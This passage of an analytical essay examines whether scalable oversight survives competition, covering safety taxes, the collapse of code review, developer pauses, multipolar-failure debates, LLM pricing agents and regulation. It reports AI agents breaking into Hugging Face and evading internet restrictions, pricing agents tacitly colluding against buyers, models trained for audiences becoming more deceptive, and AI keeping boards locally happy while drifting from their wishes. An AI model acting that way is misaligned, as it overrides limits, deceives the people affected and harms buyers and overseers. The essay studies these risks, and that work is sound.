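Most measurements of the alignment tax come from training models to refuse harmful requests, a narrower aim than scalable oversight. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an existing open model trained to reason at length and gave it further safety training, using examples with either long reasoning before each refusal or short, almost identical refusals. They then measured the model's accuracy on three sets of maths and science questions and how often it gave harmful answers.

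| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With long-reasoning safety examples | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model almost harmless, but it lowered accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight powerful processors, so nearly all of the tax was lost capability.

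The loss in accuracy varied a lot between models. With long-reasoning examples, a second model lost only one point on graduate-level science questions, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A third lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues used a simplified process with just 1,000 safety examples, so their results are better evidence about quick fixes than about the loss a large developer would face.

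Researchers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" require. It cites evidence that training on human feedback can weaken a model's translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that known remedies reduce the loss but don't quite eliminate it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the reasoning performance a model loses in safety training, and presents a training method meant to reduce that loss to zero. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method, which, before safety training begins, freezes the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning.

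Training a model to make its work easy to check can make the model less capable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could verify. People also became better at judging its solutions, but it did worse on tests than a model trained only to be correct. Jan Leike had called this loss the legibility tax in 2022.

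*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss by leaving the problem-solving model alone and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that's easier to check. The solutions became more readable without losing accuracy, though the researchers had not yet tested the translations on people. Instead of losing capability, the developer pays to run the second model on every solution that someone wants to check.

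If developers do nothing, the readability of models' reasoning may decline. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), models trained only to give correct answers wrote the least readable reasoning, scoring 2.1 points below the original model on a legibility measure. Training that rewarded models for reasoning that led to their answers raised the score by 1.5 points. These differences are small, but developers who compete on correct answers alone would be training models toward less readable reasoning.

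*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds wide agreement among leading developers and researchers that readable reasoning is valuable and under threat. It recommends that companies publish five indicators of how well people can monitor their models, partly so that a company risks its reputation if it lets readability slip. Each indicator has already been published by at least one leading developer. In the race model, information makes things worse because teams learn how close their rivals are. These disclosures would instead show how careful rivals are, which might reassure a company that it can be careful too without falling too far behind.

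### What happened to human review at one company

Human review is the kind of oversight most likely to slow a company's growth. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study used records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

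The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
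| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People did more careful reviewing than before, writing comments on roughly 65 of these, up from 39. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. If the company had required written comments on 39 percent of pull requests, and its reviewers had still commented on only 65, it could have produced only about 167 pull requests, little more than half of its actual output. A company facing fast-growing rivals would find that limit hard to accept.

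He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes after AI-written changes were no more common than new features. The lost reviews may have added little, in which case the company was right to save the time. But these measures cover short periods and miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company's target measured the extra output but not the change in who was checking it, much as the figures in Christiano's stories keep improving while people lose track of what produces them.

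*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code by people. It also cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests got no review. By contrast, He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, although AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

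The company may not have been responding to competition. Its chief technology officer set the target, and the researchers couldn't compare it with a similar firm that kept its old reviewing standards. It also gave developers unlimited AI budgets, so most companies would probably change more slowly. Still, the case shows how a company can give up human oversight without deciding to, by producing more than its reviewers can handle.

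### What developers did when safety cost them

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts for informed teams, where the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. It is also strong evidence that competition can lead a company to abandon a safety commitment, because Anthropic had built much of its reputation on safety.

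OpenAI, by contrast, slowed its work later in the year, at least for a time. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

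No rival had agreed to stop as well, so competition doesn't prevent every costly precaution. But a two-week pause costs little, since a company that doubles in size every year ends up less than 3 percent smaller than it would have been. Shelving a finished model costs more in lost sales, but it need not slow research on the next one. None of these decisions committed OpenAI to years of slower growth, which is what reduced the careful firm to 15 percent of the market.

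In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for a longer slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought that an extra year or two for alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In the two-firm example, a company that waited a year alone while its rival doubled would fall to 33 percent of the market, or to 20 percent if it waited two years, but neither company would lose share if both waited.

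Amodei's plan divides the burdens in a similar way. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, which is a fairly small burden. Limits on the pace of progress would come only through coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments, because less careful rivals would overtake a company that slowed down alone.

Other companies gave the strongest support to the easiest part of the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to adopt outside evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto Romero, in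 *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, though he still considered stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. He also argued that competition can favour safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If so, a developer recovers part of what it spends on oversight through better staff. But he gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the argument. He admits that this works best for the leading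 company, and that staying in the lead speeds up everyone else.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary from December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. This makes it hard to tell from the company's record how much it would give up if safety became much more expensive.

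OpenAI's pauses also followed failures that hurt OpenAI itself. Its agents had attacked another company, and customers have good reason to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions. A developer has much less reason to pause when its product does what the buyer wants and the harm falls on someone else. If the pricing system raises the chain's profit by confusing shoppers, the chain is satisfied, and the first developer to spend money on fixing the problem may lose the contract.

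## Whether overseeing each system secures the whole economy

Even if every company could afford AI systems that honestly tried to do what it asked, the argument for scalable oversight would still depend on its last premise, that an economy of well-overseen systems turns out well. Andrew Critch disputed that premise in a March 2021 post, and Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman answered him in the comments. Their exchange covers most of what the two sides still disagree about.

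### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells one story several times with different details. In the first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and software firms turn it into management assistants. Managers find they can let the software run their staff, and companies that automate less fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade with one another, and soon this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all its workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

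Each company's objective is roughly to maximize production in its sector. Goods become cheap and plentiful. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Lawsuits fail because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices. By the time people agree that the companies are acting against human survival, everyone depends on the factories, which are also well defended. Together, the companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

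Critch next changes who does what in the story, but every version ends the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up. In a third, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Someone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind. In the production web, competition keeps the companies moving together, because any company that slows down loses business to the rest. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down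 a particular system or company would not stop the process, and might be harder than changing the structure around it. He still considers work on individual systems valuable and arguably necessary, but he also wants people to reduce the pressure to produce and to design more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

### Are the machines misaligned?

Vanessa Kosoy objected that the systems in these stories aren't aligned with their owners. Christiano made the same point by asking why a company would maximize production if its systems served its shareholders, and why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. He also asked why machines that served people wouldn't put as much effort into securing food and oxygen as the machines in the stories put into securing electricity for their factories.

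Critch described boards that, to stay competitive, drop the check-in meetings that keep an automated chief executive on course. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to negotiate an agreement. Critch called such a system highly aligned, enough to keep the board "locally happy" under the competitive conditions it faces.

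Christiano replied that keeping someone locally happy while drifting further from what they really want is a paradigm case of misalignment. He would expect this if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies deployed today's methods anyway. He compared it to an agent that takes a person's belongings and returns them only if the owner checks every day. He also said that "every single machine" in his own 2021 story is misaligned.

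Part of the disagreement is about words, since Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. But the two descriptions also fit different events. An automated chief executive might, for example, be about to sign a contract that will poison a river. If it knows the board would object and signs because nobody asked, Christiano is right, and an honest reporter or a debate could expose the plan. If it explains the damage and the board tells it to sign because a rival will otherwise take the contract, the board has all the information oversight could provide, and the river is still poisoned. Critch's story depends on many decisions of the second kind.

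Another participant suggested that the dispute depends on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team could do one properly in a couple of days, a company that skips them starts out only slightly misaligned, and rules or agreements could keep the check-ins in place. If each one takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the problem is a shortage of oversight technology, as Christiano thinks. Christiano's expectation has some support from Engels and colleagues' games, in which overseers usually lost to much stronger opponents.

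Christiano also asked why systems that care only about production would win. Critch suggested that such systems share a simple goal and would cooperate with one another more easily than the societies that host them. Christiano argued that if American and Chinese firms made the same product, an American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold it, so competition would eliminate the cooperative firm. He asked for a concrete kind of cooperation that selection would favour, but never got an example that satisfied him.

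### Warned governments

Shulman applied the argument to governments. The United States, its allies and China have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers did not lie about an approaching catastrophe, leaders would learn that unregulated competition was going to kill them along with everyone else. These governments are few enough to bargain with each other, and their lead over smaller rivals lets them accept the alignment tax. Shulman thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its own principal would remove a "supermajority of the risk".

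This argument requires less of oversight than the full remedy does, because officials only need advisers that tell the truth about one very large danger, even if many commercial systems remain poorly supervised. The argument would fail in the world of Christiano's 2021 story, where people can't distinguish sound warnings from empty ones.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese institutions would not race to the bottom, and gave his own estimates. He put the chance at 10 percent or more, this century, that two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until it caused human extinction. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 percent at most. He said both numbers had fallen significantly over about three years, as computer scientists discussed bad outcomes more openly and governments pressed for regulation.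 Critch thus thought the many-party route at least three times as likely, though he gave no calculation behind the figures.

Shulman accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it much harder to believe that competition between corporate boards could do the same unless the AI systems were badly misaligned.

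Another commenter then adapted Critch's "flash war" into a case in which no one is knowingly reckless or has bad motives. In Critch's version, two countries promise all-out retaliation against any attack, and a faulty detection system starts the war. In the commenter's version, leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be good at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger commitments and explain them openly. Something sets off the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to step in. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems that incompetent, since an AI good enough to receive such powers should also be able to forecast the danger. The commenter answered that leaders might see the systems excel at other tasks and assume that they were good at bargaining too, and that governments have trusted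 overconfident military bureaucracies before.

Intent alignment isn't enough in this case, because the systems are honest but mistaken. Oversight could help if it tested their judgement as well as their honesty. But overseers have no known outcomes of wars between AI-run militaries to check that judgement against, so they would have to rely on simulations, which might leave out whatever causes the real failure.

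### A million nearly aligned systems

Critch had a numerical reason for treating alignment as a matter of degree. He thought it unsafe to round numbers very close to 1 up to 1, because 1^(10^6) is 1 but 0.9999^(10^6) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

If each of a million systems has a 0.9999 chance of behaving well, and failures are independent, the chance that none fails is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This is also the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if any single failure would cause one. Other assumptions give very different answers.

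| Assumption about a million systems | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent, and each one is fatal | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Failures are independent, and one in a thousand is fatal | 90% |
| Failures are independent, and only 200 or more together are fatal | Almost 100% |
| All the systems share one model and fail together, fatally | 99.99% |

In the first three cases, about a hundred of the million systems would fail, and the outcome depends on how people and the other systems respond. In the last case, nothing is left to contain the damage, and the chance that a widely used model has a flaw may be far greater than one in 10,000. Tiny failure rates can therefore matter in a large economy, but the calculation doesn't establish that they will be fatal.

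A chain of delegation fits Critch's story better. Suppose that each time a company hands over another decision, 99.99 percent of what the board wanted survives. After a thousand steps 90 percent is left, and after about 7,000 steps only half. If the board corrects the drift every hundred steps, at least 99 percent always survives. Critch's boards give up the check-ins that would keep these losses from multiplying.

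### Prices that no firm agreed to raise

Experiments with pricing agents provide a real, if small, case in which each system serves its own firm and the combined result hurts buyers.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last hundred rounds of prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Each unit cost 1 to make. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, put the competitive price in this market at about 1.47. At that price, neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

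Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. The version that repeated the profit goal produced the higher prices of the two, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. Under the other version, which pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, prices averaged 1.689 over the last 50 rounds, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average was 1.79.

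According to the experiment's demand formula, a price of 1.79 raises the two firms' combined profit from about 45 to 65 per round and lowers the benefit to buyers, measured in the same money, from about 72 to 43. Buyers lose about 28 and the firms gain about 20, so people who owned the firms and bought their products in equal measure would be worse off overall. In 2021 a commenter made a similar point to Christiano, that a person can hold shares in a company that exploits its customers and also be one of those customers.

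Fish and colleagues attributed part of the effect to the agents' avoidance of price wars. They reset the simulation to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup, while a sentence about undercutting the rival lowered it by 0.038. The agents also tended to lower and raise their prices after a rival did, which discourages price cuts. A merchant who did not want to fix prices could use such an agent in good faith. When asked in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, ChatGPT said it would not.

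The effect extends beyond prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products and chose how much of each to sell divided the market between them.

The pricing experiments come close to the concrete cooperation that Christiano had asked for. Rivals' systems coordinate without an agreement, and competition doesn't eliminate them, because both firms profit. However, the firms' owners get what they wanted. In Critch's scenario, companies ruin their own boards, and no pricing experiment shows anything like that.

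### When the coordination breaks down

The high prices depend on who is competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) set agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 against various rivals and compared their prices with the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to value future profit | 22% |
| One such agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
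| One agent with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model | 21% |
| One agent and a simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three agents told to value future profit | 36% |
| Four such agents | 11% |
| Five such agents | 3% |

These results are reassuring because real markets often have many sellers with different software, but less so if most sellers buy the same product or get the same data. A difference in model size didn't help buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it, so someone who examined one early adopter would have found no rise.

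The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a more competitive market with identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every sale and ordinary learning algorithms usually end up charging close to cost. Agents that read the full price history and set one price each round kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that received a summary and chose a spread of prices to draw from every 25 rounds moved their prices toward cost. When agents with different set-ups met, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both could stay above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions will miss part of what determines the price.

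### What one agent's overseer can see

An overseer can sometimes detect coordination by reading an agent's written reasoning. Lee and Park tested nine models and scored their profits so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 with two sellers and 0.36 with three. Its reasoning described cooperative intentions and its prices matched them, so a regulator who read the reasoning could have spotted the coordination. GPT-5 scored 0.56 with two sellers and 0.27 with three. Its reasoning accurately described which factors drove its prices, so an auditor looking for misleading explanations would have had little reason to flag it.

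| What an overseer of one agent checks | What the check could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | An order to fix prices | Innocent instructions that lead to high prices |
| The written reasoning | A plan to match the rival or avoid a price war | Whether buyers pay more than under competition |
| The firm's prices and profit | That the agent earns well | Where the competitive price lies |
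| Responses to invented rival prices | Whether the agent answers price cuts with cuts | How the real rivals' agents will respond |

An auditor can tell that a price of 1.79 is too high only by knowing that competition would have produced 1.47, which depends on costs and demand across the market. Lee and Park therefore recommend auditing prices as well as the agents' reasoning, but price audits need this market-wide data and may not show which agent is responsible. Lee and Park also suggest testing agents on hypothetical moves by competitors, though an agent that recognizes the test may reason differently.

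Better oversight would not necessarily change the price, because an overseer who works for the firm has little reason to object to a high profit. A firm that wanted competitive prices could try instructing its AI agents to set them, since instructions already give it some control. Milder instructions lowered prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment, and Keppo and colleagues found that explicit instructions to avoid collusion influenced GPT-5-mini agents.

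### From companies to whole societies

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended the worry to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They point out that institutions serve people partly because people can vote or shop elsewhere, and partly because institutions need their work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and votes and purchases may also count for less. These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their money on shaping politics and news, and a government that has become less responsive to its citizens is less likely to restrain those companies.

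Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence through gradual progress, without a sudden takeover, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Their argument doesn't assume that companies maximize production for its own sake, so Christiano's question about why a company would do that is a weaker objection to it.

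Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Kulveit and colleagues in 2025 much as Kosoy and Christiano had replied to Critch. He was sceptical that such a failure was plausible if developers could align individual systems at little extra cost, and he was more concerned that a few people would use AI to seize power. The reply is persuasive about people who still own or command capable systems, because an honest AI adviser would tell them that their influence was shrinking while they could still act. It is weaker about a worker who owns nothing, since the adviser can describe the problem but can't replace her wage or bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues, however, need to explain why the many people who have influence early on would ignore good advice about how to keep it.

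Other researchers have started to study the interactions between systems and how to supervise them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides the failures into miscoordination between systems with compatible goals, conflict, and unwanted cooperation. The flash war is an example of conflict, and the pricing experiments are examples of unwanted cooperation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that general ability will first appear in groups of specialised agents that trade tasks. It proposes controlled markets with audits, records of each agent's reputation and rules for transactions. Unlike the overseer of a single pricing agent, the operator of such a market could see every seller's prices at once, but would still need some estimate of costs to recognise a price that was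 too high.

### What each side would have to show

To defend the claim that overseeing each system is enough, Christiano's side would have to show that well-overseen systems report bad news nobody asked for, including slow harm spread over thousands of decisions, and that principals act on it while a rival is gaining on them. Researchers could test the second point by putting people in charge of competing simulated companies, giving them honest advisers, and seeing whether they keep their check-ins or agree with each other to slow down. If they usually did, Shulman's confidence in warned governments would look more reasonable, although states have armies and secrets that players in an experiment lack.

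Critch's side would need a case in which systems that honestly serve their principals leave them worse off, even after everyone has seen the warning and had a chance to negotiate. High prices for buyers don't meet that standard. The software company whose reviewers fell behind its AI-written code comes closer, because it gave up oversight to produce more, but He and colleagues found no clear harm to the company. Critch's side would also need to show that the process survives intervention by a government powerful enough to stop it. To support his advice about research, Critch would also have to show that one more researcher does more good by working on cooperation than by making alignment cheaper. Christiano doubts this last claim most, because he thinks the main cost of preserving human values comes from aligning each system. Shulman adds that aligned AI systems could eventually do much of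 the technical work on cooperation.

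## AI that serves a firm or a state at the public's expense

The agents in the pricing experiments served their firms well, but buyers paid more and had no agent working for them. Suppose scalable oversight succeeds completely, so that every system honestly tries to do what its principal wants, tells its principal everything it knows and never tampers with a record. Christiano's definition of intent alignment puts no limit on what the principal may want, so a system that helps its principal hide a product's dangers can fully meet the definition.

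In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, smoke from a steelworks dirties the neighbours' washing, and neither the steelmaker nor the customer pays for the damage.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, complain that writers on alignment often refer to "our" goals without explaining who "we" are. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effect on anyone else, from social alignment, in which its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They read Christiano's definition as a case of direct alignment.

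One of their examples has two versions. In both, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarized. In the first version, Mark is dismayed. He gave the system too narrow a goal, so this is a failure of direct alignment, and an earlier warning from an overseer would have helped. In the second version, Mark learns about the polarization and carries on. The system is doing what he wants, so this is a failure of social alignment, and he would learn nothing new from a better report.

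It is harder to say what society wants than what Mark wants. One could score outcomes by total welfare or by the welfare of the worst-off person, but people disagree about which to use. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few plausible conditions, no rule for combining people's preferences always produces a complete and consistent ranking unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings on which people generally agree. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. A supermarket's pricing system would fail this test if it deceived shoppers, but not necessarily if it saved most customers money at some cost to pensioners.

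Social alignment doesn't require a system to avoid every externality. A company that improves its product takes business from its rivals, and most societies allow this because consumers benefit. Whether a system is socially aligned also depends on which group one considers. A company's AI might serve its workers, shareholders and suppliers well while harming the rest of the country, and a country's AI might do the same to other countries. People agree on less as the group grows, but Korinek and Balwit think almost everyone would agree on some things, such as avoiding human extinction and not replacing all human labour without ensuring people have enough to live on.

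### A levy on the harm a regulator can measure

Suppose a factory can use either of two processes. Process A earns the owner 10 and harms nobody. Process B earns the owner 12 but costs people outside the factory 8. Society as a whole is better off with A, which produces 10, than with B, which produces 12 − 8 = 4. An AI system that faithfully serves the owner picks B. The owner could pay for debates, audits and an honest reporter, and the system would still pick B, because it was right about the profit.

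The information might change the decision of an owner who cares about the neighbours. If the owner gives each unit of the neighbours' losses a weight of w, B is worth 12 − 8w, which is less than 10 when w is more than a quarter. An owner whose w is less than a quarter will choose B even after reading an accurate report on the damage.

Now suppose that a regulator charges the factory for whatever harm it can measure.

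| Share of the harm the regulator measures | Levy on B | What B earns after the levy | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | B |
| An eighth | 1 | 11 | B |
| A quarter | 2 | 10 | Either |
| A half | 4 | 8 | A |
| All | 8 | 4 | A |

B loses its advantage once the regulator detects more than a quarter of the harm. AI assistance that raised the share from zero to a fifth would therefore only bring in revenue, while raising it from a fifth to a third would change what the factory does. A regulator who knows that it detects a tenth of the harm could compensate by charging more than 2.5 for each unit detected. This works only if the regulator has a fair idea of how much harm it misses and that share doesn't vary much between factories.

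The owner's system can also look for a way around the levy. Suppose a third process, C, earns 11.5 and also does 8 of harm to outsiders, but mostly in a form the regulator can't see. If the regulator detects a tenth of the harm, C earns 11.5 − 0.8 = 10.7 after the levy and beats A, while the neighbours are as badly off as they were under B. This is the incomplete score of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but here the regulator wrote it. AI assistants could help the regulator find out about C, and detecting about 19 percent of C's harm would be enough to make A the better choice for the owner.

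The neighbours could in principle solve the problem themselves by paying the owner to switch to A. They would gain 8 and the owner would lose 2, so a payment of 3 would leave both sides better off. Ten neighbours might manage this, but a million people who each lose a tiny amount probably won't, and many may not know they have lost anything.

Better measurements protect outsiders only if they reach someone able and willing to act on them, as they did when Gujarat's regulator received accurate pollution audits.

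### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how competing for an audience affects a model's honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles.

For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and each chose one. In one version of the training, the model learned to write like the message most of them preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict their comments. The researchers told the models to stay truthful, trained them on 1,024 items of each kind and tested them on another 1,024.

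The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, winning 50.1 to 57.5 percent of the contests. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged problems. The ranges in the table cover the two kinds of training.

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4–2.6% |
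| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9–30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5–25.0% |
| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.7–1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5–6.6% |

Results got worse in nine of the ten before-and-after comparisons. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

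El and Zou's abstract makes the effect sound larger than it is. It reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales, meaning that the trained model won 56.3 percent of its contests, and a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, from about 23 to 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024. These two figures come from models trained with different methods, and the abstract's election figures also mix the two models. El and Zou averaged three runs of the grader, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

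El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience that they described by age, income and other demographic facts. The trained models won as reliably as before, but the side effects were less consistent. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18 percent on average and populist rhetoric by 19 percent, while election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The evidence is therefore strongest for misleading sales pitches and populism, though people may dispute whether populism is a fault. El and Zou count it as one because it oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in institutions and divides people.

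Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. Training on simulated customers can therefore produce pitches that real people like. Real customers might not keep rewarding false claims, though, since a buyer can find out what a watch case is made of.

The simulated customers had no such chance, because they saw only the pitches. The grader also saw the product description, and it agreed with human judges on about 90 of 100 examples. A seller could run a similar check on every pitch before using it, but has little motive to. Training Llama on comments won about 59 extra sales per 1,000 contests and added about three misleading pitches. A regulator that caught every misleading pitch would have to fine the seller more than the profit on 18 sales for each one to cancel the whole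 gain. A much smaller fine might be enough to make the seller run the check, since rewriting a few pitches costs almost nothing.

A developer can also limit what its customers do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini in the same way, OpenAI's service blocked training on election material. They found no comparable restriction on sales or on attracting attention.

### When the principal is a state

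A factory owner who harms the neighbours may have to answer to a government. If the government is doing the harm, people have to rely on courts, elections, pressure from abroad, or officials who refuse to take part. Scalable oversight could weaken these protections, because a government can use the same methods to learn more about its citizens.

Korinek and Balwit point out that surveillance used to need so much labour that governments watched only a few important suspects, so a law against watching everyone would have been unnecessary. Suppose a city has a million residents who each send 20 messages a day, and an officer can read 1,000 messages a day. Reading everything would take 20,000 officers. If an AI system reads the messages and passes on one in 10,000, two officers are enough.

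Amplification could also help officials identify dissenters. An official who wants to know which workers might organise a strike could split the question into who has complained about pay, who has met whom, and who has influence over the others. Even a benign measurement could be misused in this way. A city that wants to know whether residents feel safe or are just afraid to complain has to find out what they think in private, and a hostile government could use the same information to find its critics. Better judgement might spare some people who were wrongly suspected, but it would also help the government find the real critics.

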